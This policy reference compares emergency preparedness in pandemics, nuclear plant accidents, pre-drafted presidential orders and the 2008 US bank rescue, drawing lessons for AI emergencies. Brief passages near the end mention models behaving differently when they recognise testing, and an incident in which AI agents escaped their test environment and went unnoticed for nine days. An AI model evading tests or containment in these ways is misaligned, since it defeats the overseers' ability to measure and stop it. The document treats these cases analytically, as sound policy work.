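Hallett's ten recommendations include a new strategy that officials reassess at least every three years, a national pandemic exercise at the same interval, and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. She also recommends that the government publish its findings within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, and that it stop having one department lead on each type of emergency.

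Before Hallett's report, the government published a resilience framework in 2022 and a new biological security strategy in 2023, and it now makes an annual statement on resilience to Parliament. Hallett was unimpressed by the framework, which had deadlines as late as 2030 and no new money. The four UK governments had responded to her recommendations by January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. In autumn 2025 Britain held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus. Unlike Cygnus, it began with a disease emerging and included attempts to contain it.

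### The American playbook

American officials had a document closer to what this reference calls a policy playbook. Staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, wrote it in 2016 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The 69-page document covered dangerous new infectious diseases in general, including novel coronaviruses, so it was broader than the British strategy.

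The playbook consisted largely of questions for officials to answer as an outbreak developed, such as how confident they were in the rate at which health services were detecting cases, and whether diagnostic capacity was keeping up. Some questions depended on the answers to others. If health workers had enough protective equipment, officials should ask what would signal that supplies were running out; if not, they should ask whether to release equipment from the national stockpile to the states.

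For an outbreak in the United States, the playbook had four colour-coded levels: normal operations, elevated threat, credible threat and declared public health emergency. For each level, it listed decisions and the agencies responsible. Officials were expected to consider measures at each level, but none started automatically.

Politico revealed the playbook in March 2020 and reported that the Trump administration had not followed it. Former officials said they had briefed the new administration on it in 2017, though some added that it never completed the process for becoming government policy. A National Security Council official replied that the playbook was dated and that newer biodefence plans had superseded it. In May 2020 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said the Obama administration had left no plan, but withdrew the claim three days later. The White House then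 accepted that the document existed but called it inadequate and pointed to its own later plans.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether the playbook still applied. In 2018, the White House had merged the council's global health security directorate, the natural office to oversee the playbook, into a larger one. Defenders of the merger say that the council kept the expertise. But no official was required to consult the playbook when a new virus appeared, or to explain in writing why a later plan was better.

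Following the playbook could have prompted an earlier discussion of masks and tests, but it would not have guaranteed a good response. The government would still have needed to obtain the masks and tests, and a president could have read every question in the playbook and still chosen to wait. Britain's draft bill was easier to use because ministers needed legislation and officials already had a draft.

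### An office to own the plan

Congress tried to settle who was responsible for pandemic preparedness with the PREVENT Pandemics Act, signed in December 2022. The Act created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy within the Executive Office of the President. The office's duties include advising the president, clarifying which agency is responsible for what, and running drills, according to *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* in Georgetown Security Studies Review. The article proposes similar functions for AI, because the government had ordered tests for dangerous AI capabilities without deciding what to do if a model had them.

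The office opened in 2023. In 2025, after the change of administration, press reports said it had hardly any staff. Gerald Parker, who led the White House's work on biosecurity and pandemics, resigned that July. A statute can require an office to exist without ensuring that a president staffs it.

### Did preparedness scores predict outcomes?

The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries for their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, with scores of 83.5 and 77.9 out of 100. Both countries went on to have high death tolls from COVID-19. By June 2023, the official British count was over 225,000.

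Two countries are too few to show whether such scores are useful in general. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. The study adjusted for differences such as the age of the population, because the virus killed far more old people than young ones. Neither the index nor other measures of preparedness were meaningfully associated with infection rates or the share of infected people who died.

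Higher trust did correlate with fewer infections. The researchers estimated that there might have been 13 percent fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40 percent fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of this kind cannot establish.

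Ledesma, Isaac, Dowell and colleagues (2023) reached a result more favourable to the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They argued that earlier comparisons had made countries that counted their dead well look worse, and that many high-scoring countries had old populations. Using age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries, they found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. Several of the researchers had worked on the index and so had an interest in the result, but correcting for undercounted deaths and for age is reasonable.

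The index's defenders also distinguish between having a capacity and using it. Staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-published the index, still listed the United States among the best-prepared countries in their foreword to Bentz (2021), *Learning from Catastrophe*, while acknowledging its enormous losses. But if leaders can have the right capacities and not use them, a government can't infer much from a high score about how it will perform. The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes, and neither tested whether a specific plan, such as the American playbook or the British strategy, changed what officials did. Hallett thinks anyone who had asked what Britain was prepared for would have learned that it was ready to carry out the 2011 strategy.

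## Nuclear emergencies: fixed warning levels and orders drafted in advance

The American pandemic playbook had four threat levels but no set measurements for moving from one to the next. At US nuclear power plants, a reading above a fixed value puts the plant in an emergency class, which triggers a response that officials have already planned. For nuclear war, the US government instead drafted the president's orders in advance and kept them secret.

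### The evacuation advice at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Radiation levels outside the plant stayed low. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took about two days to understand how serious the accident was. Its senior managers were in Maryland and could get little current information from the site.

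On the morning of Friday 30 March, NRC officials heard of a radiation reading of 1,200 millirem per hour. The average American receives a radiation dose of about 620 millirem a year. In *The NRC at Three Mile Island*, a blog post hostile to the agency, Devanney says the reading was taken just above the plant's stack, where no member of the public could have been. Some officials misinterpreted the burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation.

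*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, then told a colleague named Collins to pass the recommendation to the state. Collins himself apparently chose the distance of 10 miles downwind. The head of the state's emergency agency phoned the lieutenant governor, who promised to call Governor Thornburgh. Thomas Gerusky, who ran the state's radiation bureau, knew about the reading and thought an evacuation unnecessary. He found the governor's phone lines busy and went to argue against it in person.

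The officials also disagreed about what evidence to act on. Gerusky's bureau looked at actual radiation levels and advised no protective action. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried about what the reactor might release next and suggested that pregnant women and young children leave. Either approach was defensible, but nobody had chosen between them beforehand. At about 12:30 pm, Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Many other people left too. The advisory lasted until 9 April.

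A second false alarm followed over the weekend. Some NRC officials calculated that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor would soon contain enough oxygen to burn or explode, and the commissioners started drafting new evacuation advice. NRC staff members and an employee of the reactor's manufacturer had supplied the correct chemistry, but the NRC relied on other advice until several laboratories and companies corrected the error on Sunday.

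The existing plans were little help. The NRC required the plant to plan for a two-mile radius and Pennsylvania required five miles, but during the accident officials were hurriedly planning for 10 and 20 miles. No hospitals were within five miles, but several were in the larger zones. The NRC expected to give a few hours' warning, but hospital administrators said they would need substantially longer. None of the communities within five miles had an emergency plan. According to the President's Commission, emergency planning had been a low priority at the NRC partly because the agency trusted its reactor safeguards and partly because it did not want to worry the public.

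### Four classes with measurable triggers

Before it licenses a plant to operate, the NRC now has to find "reasonable assurance" that adequate protective measures can and will be taken. Every plant must also use the same four emergency classes, defined in the NRC's *Emergency Classification*. The doses in the table come from NEI (2024), in which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, revised its classification method for plants. They are projected doses to a person at or beyond a set point, such as the edge of the site.

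| Class | Condition of the plant | What the declaration starts | Dose trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety could decline | Staff get ready and handle information systematically | None |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand by; outside authorities get plant data | 10 millirem |
| Site area emergency | Major failures of functions that protect the public, actual or likely | Response centres open; monitoring teams go out; evacuation staff take up their posts | 100 millirem |
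| General emergency | Substantial core damage, actual or imminent, or loss of physical control of the plant | Planned protection of the public | 1,000 millirem |

Emergency action levels are the conditions that put a plant in a class. The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes them as predetermined, site-specific and observable. Radiation dose is one such condition, and loss of power is another. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, a plant that loses both its outside power and its backup generators moves up the classes, reaching a general emergency if the outage is prolonged. The most serious condition sets the class, even if the others are minor.

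Other action levels depend on the condition of the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world: the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building. At Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska, a reading above 240 rem (240,000 millirem) per hour on a monitor inside the containment is enough by itself to show that the cooling system has been breached. The plant declares an alert if the cladding or cooling system is lost or threatened, and a site area emergency if any two barriers are lost or threatened. A general emergency requires the loss of two barriers and at least a threat to the third.

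NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), an earlier version of the method that the NRC has endorsed, calls for these triggers to use objective criteria and for two plants facing similar events to reach the same class. Trigger values must lie within an instrument's calibrated range. Plants should not use "off-scale high" as a trigger, because operators may be unable to tell such a reading from a broken instrument. A separate provision lets the emergency director declare a class on judgement, since no list of conditions can be complete.

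The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends early protective action at projected doses of 1,000 to 5,000 millirem. It set that range by weighing the health risks of radiation against the costs and risks of moving people or keeping them indoors. The trigger for a general emergency is the bottom of the range, 1,000 millirem, and an alert starts at 1 percent of that, or 10 millirem.

### From one reading to an evacuation

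Engineers work out in advance what reading on a nuclear plant's exhaust stack monitor would indicate a general emergency. They start from a dose of 1,000 millirem at the edge of the site and calculate backwards, assuming a particular mix of radioactive material and particular weather.

1. **Check the reading.** Operators compare it with related instruments or test the monitor. The trigger requires the reading to stay high for 15 minutes, but the emergency director should declare as soon as it seems likely to last that long.
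2. **Use better information if there is any.** If staff have already projected the dose from actual plant conditions and weather, that projection takes precedence over the monitor.
3. **Declare the class.** The plant has 15 minutes from the time the indications are available to assess them and declare a general emergency.
4. **Notify and recommend.** The plant must be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. Under NRC guidance, it should send recommended protective actions with the notification.
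5. **Decide.** The governor or another designated official chooses between evacuation and sheltering, and may add potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid. A comment quoted in the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025) puts the time for this decision at 15 minutes.

The three intervals add up to 45 minutes. The 15-minute notification rule dates from accident studies of the 1970s, which assumed that radioactive material could start escaping 30 minutes after an accident began. In the worst case, officials could still have been deciding what to do when the release started. The NRC now thinks more time would be available and is considering whether a slower process would produce better decisions.

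The reading at Three Mile Island would have caused less confusion under this system. The plant's staff would have had to convert the dose rate measured above the stack into a projected dose at the site boundary before recommending anything. The recommendation would also have come from the plant, where people knew what the instrument had measured. The system would have helped less with the hydrogen bubble, because officials had no instrument to measure it and were relying on a calculation.

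The 2024 revision removes some triggers that did not work well. One required a plant to declare an unusual event if releases stayed above twice the permitted limit for an hour, but NEI judged the safety risk too low for an emergency declaration. Another relied on liquid waste samples that staff might need several hours to collect and analyse, but they had only 15 minutes to assess the event.

### Planning zones and exercises

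US nuclear plants have two zones for detailed emergency planning. Within about 10 miles, people could inhale radioactive material or be exposed to a passing plume, so authorities prepare for evacuation and sheltering. Within 50 miles, the main concern is contaminated food and water, which officials would test and, if necessary, remove from sale. NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* notes that state officials can extend protective measures beyond either zone.

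Plants must also hold a major exercise with state and local authorities every two years. These exercises seem to have had a lasting effect on preparedness nearby. Bentz interviewed dozens of practitioners and found that officials in states with reactors knew the federal guidance and protocols better than those in other states. Away from nuclear plants and a few major cities, most local emergency agencies were unlikely to be ready for a radiation emergency. Exercises also tended to focus on plant accidents, so the preparation might not carry over to an attack.

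The zones may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed letting all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, with zones adapted to each design. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* presents this as a way to speed up licensing while keeping the reasonable-assurance standard. A smaller zone makes sense for a reactor that cannot release much. But Three Mile Island is a reason for caution, because confidence in reactor designs was one reason the NRC neglected planning before 1979. The proposal appears to have still been pending in October, when the agency finalised a rule on a different subject, its first major reactor rule under the same presidential order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

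### Fukushima and the harm from evacuation

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the electrical systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores were damaged. That evening the prefecture told people within 2 kilometres to leave. The national government extended this to 3 kilometres about half an hour later, to 10 early the next morning and to 20 by that evening, after a hydrogen explosion. The four orders came within 22 hours, and some people had to move repeatedly.

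On 15 March 2011 the Japanese government told people between 20 and 30 kilometres from the Fukushima Daiichi plant to stay indoors, and ten days later it encouraged them to leave voluntarily. In April it ordered the evacuation of areas beyond 20 kilometres where fallout had been heavy, including the village of Iitate. Wind and rain had carried contamination north-west, so the circular zones left out some heavily contaminated places while including others with fairly little fallout.

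The US government advised its citizens in Japan to stay at least 50 miles away, five times the radius of the American evacuation planning zone. Its projections assumed severe damage to both a reactor and a pool of spent fuel. The NRC's chairman had said that one pool was dry, but it turned out to contain water. Because officials had lacked an instrument to measure the water level, the NRC later ordered American plants to install reliable gauges in their pools, with independent power. NEI added emergency action levels based on these gauges.

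Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster rather than to the earthquake and tsunami themselves. The count includes people displaced by the tsunami rather than the nuclear evacuation, and local panels decide which deaths qualify. However, Miyagi Prefecture, where the tsunami killed far more people, recorded only about 930 such deaths. The evacuation was probably responsible for much of the difference.

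Frail people were at greatest risk. Tanigawa and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2012) reported that more than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and care homes. Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied five nursing homes evacuated from the city of Minamisoma and found that residents' mortality was about 2.7 times as high as before the disaster. The increase varied a lot between homes, and at least one had no detectable increase, which suggests that how staff carried out the move also mattered.

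Estimates of deaths from radiation are much lower. For compensation purposes, the Japanese government has accepted that exposure caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. The UN's scientific committee on radiation reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012) estimated an eventual 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. They assumed that risk is proportional to dose even at very small doses, which is disputed.

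These figures do not show whether the evacuation did more harm than good, because the radiation deaths occurred, or will occur, in a population that had largely left. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson estimate that the evacuation prevented at most 245 deaths. If so, the evacuation as a whole probably killed more people than it saved.

Officials could not have known much of this on 12 March. Three reactors had lost cooling, further explosions were possible, and officials could not count on the wind blowing most of the material out to sea, as it did. Evacuating healthy people from the area nearest the plant was reasonable. Putting hospital patients on buses without proper medical care was much harder to justify, because they could have sheltered for a few days while someone arranged suitable transport and beds. American hospital administrators had warned in 1979 that such arrangements take time. Officials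 could decide more slowly, and with better measurements, whether to keep people away for years.

Evacuation did much more harm to frail people, so under the threshold model in the first section, moving them required a higher probability of a serious release. Thornburgh had in effect used a lower threshold for the people most sensitive to radiation, whom he moved first. With a single trigger for everyone, some people may be evacuated too late and others too early.

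In 2020 Thomas McKenna petitioned the NRC to require that protective actions be likely to do more good than harm, counting deaths from displacement as well as radiation. PRIA's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025), an automated summary of the agency's notice, reports his estimates that displacement would kill 12 people for each radiation death in one scenario and 24 to 600 in others. These figures describe hypothetical American accidents and depend on his assumptions, but their wide range is a reason not to use one ratio for every accident.

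Opponents of the petition wanted evacuation planning expanded and feared that the change would reduce the industry's responsibility to victims. The NRC disagreed. In 2014, after considering Fukushima, it had refused to enlarge the planning zones, and in 2025 it agreed to consider McKenna's concerns in its rulemaking. It also noted that the EPA tells analysts to use realistic estimates, since a worst-case projection can lead to an unnecessary evacuation.

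### Presidential Emergency Action Documents

President Eisenhower's administration began drafting Presidential Emergency Action Documents, or PEADs, as part of its plans to keep the government running after a Soviet nuclear attack. PEADs are proclamations, executive orders and messages to Congress that a president can sign as soon as an emergency occurs. Later administrations extended them to other emergencies that could disrupt normal government operations.

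The government has never released a PEAD. What outsiders know comes from related memos, manuals and budget requests, many of them collected by the Brennan Center. Records from the early decades describe drafts that would have:

- suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court;
- allowed the detention of "alien enemies" and other people considered dangerous;
- imposed forms of martial law and created military areas;
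- authorised searches and seizures under a general warrant;
- censored news reports.

None of this shows what the current versions contain. According to the Brennan Center, there were 56 PEADs in 2018, up from 48 a couple of decades earlier.

Officials revise the documents periodically, and Justice Department lawyers review them. In 2022 the Brennan Center published about 500 pages from George W. Bush's presidential library on his administration's review of the documents. The library withheld some 6,000 more pages as classified. The released pages indicate that at least one draft concerned a 1934 law that lets the president take control of communications networks in wartime, and that officials considered whether a 2008 Supreme Court ruling on habeas corpus required changes to the documents. The 1934 law could matter for AI if the government wanted to cut off a system's internet access, although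 Congress wrote it for telegraph, telephone and radio.

Prepared orders need revision because they can outlast their legal basis. In 1971, for example, Congress prohibited the detention of citizens except under an act of Congress. Any older draft that relied on the president's own authority to detain citizens would have needed rewriting, but the public cannot check whether this was done.

The main objection to PEADs is that Congress has apparently never overseen them. The executive branch must tell at least some members of Congress about covert intelligence operations but has no similar duty for PEADs, and the Brennan Center found no evidence that it had shared them with the relevant committees. If a president signed one, legislators and judges would see its legal theory for the first time during the emergency. The limits on emergency powers discussed earlier would be hard to apply to orders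 legislators had never read.

There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. An enemy who knew how the government planned to keep operating after an attack could try to stop it from doing so. Lawyers may consider extreme cases more candidly in private, and a leaked draft about mass detention could cause alarm even if nobody intended to use it. A draft also has no legal force until a president signs it, and signing it cannot give the president powers beyond those the Constitution and statutes provide.

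These arguments are strongest for operational details, such as where officials would go and how they would communicate. They are weaker for the legal claims, because an enemy gains little from knowing which statute the president would cite. Congressional committees could also read current drafts in confidence, and the government could publish old ones after replacing them. Neither step would slow a president down in an emergency. In 2020 Senator Edward Markey introduced the REIGN Act, which would have required presidents to give PEADs to congressional committees.

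### Where the analogy with AI holds and where it fails

Engineers can convert a radiation reading into a dose at the site boundary, and decades of health research connect dose to risk. No comparable method exists for AI capability tests. A model may outperform most virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but nobody can translate its test score into the probability that someone uses the model to build a weapon. That probability depends on factors such as the user's skill, access to materials and the safeguards in place. An official who sets a threshold at a given score has to guess at the effect of each factor.

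A model's score can also change with test conditions, including the instructions it gets, the tools it can use, the number of attempts and how hard the testers work to bring out its abilities. Testers who put in too little effort will underestimate those abilities. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that radiation monitoring does not have. Capability thresholds, including those proposed for China, would therefore need a standard test procedure as well as a number.

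NEI's rule about off-scale readings also applies to AI tests. When a model gets nearly every question right, the test can no longer distinguish a moderately dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. A careful evaluation can also take days or weeks. A test that slow could support a decision on whether to release a model, but it would be a poor trigger for stopping an incident already under way.

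The nuclear analogy works better for safeguards than for capabilities. Reactor emergency classes depend partly on how many barriers have failed, which operators can observe without predicting exactly how much harm will follow. An AI developer could use a similar scheme when testing an agent. The barriers might be the isolated environment, the monitoring system and the developer's ability to stop the agent. Losing one would count as an alert, losing two would require the developer to notify the government, and losing all three would start a government response.

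In the Hugging Face attack, two of these barriers failed, since the agents got out of their test environment and OpenAI did not identify them for nine days. But the scheme would have worked only if someone had noticed these failures. A regulator might first have to require instruments to detect them, such as an independent record of an agent's network traffic, as happened with fuel pools after Fukushima.

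The reactor rules also include a narrow testing exclusion, which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. Operators need not declare an emergency when planned work produces an expected reading, as long as the work goes as planned and the plant stays within the limits of its licence.

A nuclear plant has a fixed location and officials know who lives within 10 miles, but a copied AI model can run anywhere. The counterpart of a planning zone would therefore be a list of the cloud companies that might be hosting the model and the users who depend on it. The list would also need to identify users who could be harmed far more than others by a shutdown, as some people were by the evacuation at Fukushima. A hospital, for example, might need time to move to a backup.

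Pre-drafted presidential orders could save time in an AI emergency, but PEADs are a poor model for them. The original PEADs were written for a nuclear attack, which would have been hard to mistake for anything else. Evidence of an AI emergency may be disputed for days, and a pre-drafted order would not resolve the dispute. Many PEADs also direct government agencies, which can prepare in secret, whereas an AI shutdown order would direct private companies. Those companies cannot build the necessary controls or rehearse using them if they do not know the order exists.

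## The US bank rescue plan drafted in April 2008

In April 2008 two officials at the US Treasury, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, finished a ten-page plan for rescuing the country's banks. Every option in the plan needed congressional approval, unlike a pre-drafted emergency order, which a president can sign in minutes. The Treasury did not ask Congress for that approval until September, when the financial system was already failing.

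### Four ways to rescue the banks

Henry Paulson told his staff to prepare for a financial shock soon after he became Treasury secretary in 2006. Swagel (2009), a former Treasury official, recalls in *The Financial Crisis* that the staff considered terrorist attacks, blackouts and the failure of a large financial firm, but prepared only broad outlines of a response. In February 2008 Paulson asked for options for a worsening crisis, according to *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, by three other former Treasury officials (Jester, Nason and Norton 2018). The work became urgent in mid-March, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, financed its sale to J. P. Morgan.

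Kashkari and Swagel's memo, "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", went through more than a dozen versions as they discussed it with colleagues and the Federal Reserve. Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, on 15 April, according to a note by the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, reposted in *CNBC: Treasury's Secret 'Break The Glass' Plan* (2013).

The memo was confidential, probably because investors would have learned from a leak that the government thought the banks might need rescuing. Bankers had a similar worry when Paulson urged them to raise more capital in 2007. Most resisted, partly because it would make them look weak.

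The memo compared four options. The first drawback in the table comes from the memo, as Sorkin quotes it, and the others come from the former officials' later accounts.

| Option | How it would help | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Buy mortgage assets that banks could not sell | Banks get cash and investors can see what the assets are worth | Does nothing for homeowners, and banks may still not lend |
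| Insure those assets | The government covers part of any loss | The cost stays hidden until the losses arrive |
| Buy shares in banks | Adds capital directly | The government becomes a part-owner |
| Refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans | Fewer borrowers default, so the assets gain value | Public money helps borrowers whom many voters thought irresponsible |

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, and it absorbs losses. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $92 of debts, so its capital is $8. If the government pays $5 for a security that the bank values at $5, the bank has cash instead of a doubtful asset, but its capital is still $8. If the government spends the same $5 on new shares in the bank, capital rises to $13. Buying assets adds capital only if the government pays more than the value in the bank's books, or if the purchases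 raise the market value of what the bank still owns.

Paulson preferred buying assets because he disliked anything that resembled nationalisation and expected that announcing a large fund would itself push prices up. The memo proposed $500 billion, at a time when one estimate put US financial institutions' mortgage losses at $250 billion.

The plan was thin by the standards of the seven parts listed in the first section. *Break the Glass* (McCormick, 2023) quotes an interview in which Kashkari later described it as "No details, just concepts". The memo gave Paulson a scenario and a list of measures, but he had no legal authority to take any of them and no draft law to send to Congress.

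### Why the Treasury did not ask sooner

Officials expected Congress to refuse. The economy was still growing in the spring of 2008, tax rebates from an earlier stimulus law were about to go out, and relations between the Democratic leadership and the Bush White House were poor. Swagel thought it "unimaginable" that Congress would give the secretary such a fund, especially if the money would not be spent at once. He believed Congress would act only when Paulson and Bernanke could say that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

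Jester and colleagues add that a failed request might have set off the collapse the Treasury wanted to prevent. Banks are especially vulnerable because they borrow money that lenders can withdraw quickly. If lenders learn that the Treasury wants $500 billion for the banks and cannot get it, each has a reason to withdraw its money before the others do.

The Treasury made one earlier request, for a different purpose. On 13 July 2008 Paulson asked for power to lend to and invest in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that financed much of the US mortgage market. Congress passed a law granting this power by 30 July. Paulson hoped he would not need to use the money if investors knew he had it, but they still doubted that the companies were solvent. The government took control of both on 7 September under the July law.

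So Congress could act in under three weeks, and the request did not cause a collapse. But the request revealed little because the companies' troubles were already public in July, whereas a request in April on behalf of banks that still said they were sound would have revealed much more. The July law also supports Swagel's view that a government could not obtain such a power and keep it in reserve.

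### From three pages to an Act

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG the next day. A large money market fund could no longer repay its savers in full, though savers had treated such funds as being as safe as bank accounts. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds between 5 and 19 September, and large companies told the Treasury they were struggling to borrow.

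On the evening of 18 September, Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that they needed authority to buy the banks' unsaleable assets. The Treasury already knew the options from the April memo, which probably helped it settle on a request so quickly. Share prices had risen strongly that afternoon after Senator Charles Schumer said that a comprehensive solution was coming. By then the crisis was obvious, and news of a plan reassured investors.

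According to Swagel, the Treasury sent Congress its bill on 20 September. The three-page bill asked for $700 billion to buy "mortgage-related assets". It required reports to Congress but barred review by any court or agency, and the clause excluding the courts caused an uproar. Swagel says the department meant the bill as a starting point for negotiation, and he calls its brevity a communications mistake.

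Negotiators agreed on a longer bill by 27 September, but the House of Representatives rejected it two days later by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 percent that day, wiping out more than $1 trillion in market value. The recent failure of Washington Mutual and the near-failure of Wachovia contributed to the fall, but it is still the best available evidence that a refusal by Congress could do serious damage.

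The Senate passed an amended bill, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, on 1 October. The House passed it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171, and President Bush signed it the same day (Congressional Research Service, *Auction Basics*). The Act released the $700 billion in stages. It also set up a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel, in addition to audits by the Government Accountability Office.

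Under a second definition in the Act, the Treasury could buy any financial instrument if the secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, judged the purchase necessary for financial stability. This included shares in banks.

### The switch to buying shares

Markets kept falling after the Act passed, and the Dow Jones index lost 18 percent in a week. The Treasury had planned to buy assets through reverse auctions, in which banks would compete to sell at the lowest price. But there were more than 20,000 mortgage securities, each backed by its own pool of loans. The first auction could not take place until about December and would have bought perhaps a few hundred million dollars' worth. Swagel thought later auctions might reach $5 billion to $10 billion a month, and at that rate spending even $250 billion would have taken more than two years.

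Buying shares was faster, and each dollar had more effect. Jester and colleagues estimate that a dollar of new capital supports $8 to $12 of lending, so $250 billion could support $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Between 9 and 13 October, Treasury staff turned a rough idea of the investment terms into a finished document. On 13 October, Paulson presented the terms to the heads of the nine largest banks, and all nine accepted.

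The terms were generous because the Treasury had no power to make a healthy bank take its money. Each bank could sell the government non-voting shares worth up to 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The government would receive a dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that. Paulson (2008) said when announcing the programme that government ownership of private companies was "objectionable to most Americans – me included".

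The extra interest banks charged each other for one-month loans, a measure of how little they trusted one another, fell from about 3.5 percentage points to 1. The government had also begun to guarantee new bank debt, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the capital. Jester and colleagues report that taxpayers eventually made an overall profit, but they designed the programme and have an interest in its reputation.

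The Treasury never held the auctions, because Paulson cancelled them in late October to save money for further rescues. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) reported in August 2009 that the programme had still not bought any troubled assets from banks.

This sequence raises the question of whether Congress knowingly consented to share purchases. Swagel insists that Paulson intended to buy assets and that there was no bait and switch. He also says a proposal to buy shares would have got no Republican votes in the House, and that Democrats would not have passed it alone. But Jester and colleagues write that while the Treasury was negotiating after the failed vote, Paulson told the president that a capital programme would probably be necessary. If so, many members voted for the Act on 3 October believing that the money would buy mortgage assets, when Paulson already doubted that this would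 be enough.

The flexible wording probably prevented a worse crisis, because under a law limited to mortgage assets Paulson would have had to return to Congress in mid-October. Using that flexibility also made the Treasury less trusted. By November officials doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money, and Swagel writes that they could not again ask for funds for one purpose and spend them on another.

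The April plan contained the analysis and the option that the government eventually used. The Treasury still needed the consent of Congress, and the plan did not settle which option would suit a crisis of unknown size. The plan also warned that buying assets would not help homeowners or guarantee new lending. Critics later made both complaints, and having foreseen them did not help the Treasury respond.

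### Would an earlier request have produced a better law?

Hearings in the spring might have improved the Act. Congressional staff insisted that any firm selling assets also give the government warrants, which are rights to buy the firm's own shares later at a set price. Two banks offering identical securities would then have been selling different packages, which made it harder to set the right price by auction. Another clause barred the Treasury from paying more for a security than the seller had paid. Investors had less reason to buy securities cheaply from struggling banks because they could not resell them to the Treasury at a profit.

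More time might not have removed either clause. Treasury officials objected to the second during the negotiations without success, which suggests that anger at Wall Street mattered as much as haste. The flaws did limited damage because they affected auctions that never took place.

A better argument for asking Congress early is that asking late also caused alarm. Waiting avoided the risk of a panic in April, but to persuade Congress in September, Paulson and Bernanke had to say publicly that the economy was in grave danger. Swagel accepts that this must have contributed to the sudden fall in spending that autumn, though he thinks much of the fall would have happened anyway.

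The officials were probably right not to ask for $500 billion in April. They had little chance of getting it, and a refusal could have done great damage. Their mistake was to stop preparing once they had a ten-page plan. The Treasury did not need permission to draft a bill, write standard terms for buying bank shares or design an auction, and it had five months to do so. British officials did this kind of work on the bill that became the Coronavirus Act. The work could have leaked, and from July the same staff were busy with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But the share-purchase terms took only four days to write, and if they had been written in advance, the Treasury might have announced the programme sooner than 14 October, 29 days after Lehman failed.

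A request for emergency powers over AI should be less dangerous than a request for bank rescue powers, because a model does not become more harmful when people lose confidence in it. A request aimed at one company could still drive away its customers, and a developer that expected restrictions might release its model's weights before they took effect. Both risks are smaller if a government asks for a general power before it has a particular company in mind.

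### Plans written by the banks themselves

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the largest US banking groups to write resolution plans, often called living wills, explaining how they could fail without a public rescue. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was too small to need one under the rules in force in 2023. The bank itself had filed its first plan only in December 2022, under a separate Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rule.

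On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and regulators closed it the next day without a buyer. Officials then used an existing exception for threats to the whole financial system to protect all deposits there and at Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but arranged a takeover by UBS instead, because they feared that carrying out the plan would set off an international financial crisis.

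## Proposed US playbooks for AI scenarios, and the exercises that test them

The Treasury's bank memo of April 2008 listed four options, but the Treasury had no legal authority to carry out any of them. In November 2025 the think tank CNAS proposed that the US government do the legal work for AI emergencies in advance. An interagency group would write policy playbooks for a range of AI scenarios and keep them up to date.

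### The CNAS proposal

Egan and colleagues want the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council to jointly lead the group. CAISI, the testing body now called CAISSI, would tell it what new models can do. The playbooks could include classified or privileged information where a scenario requires it.

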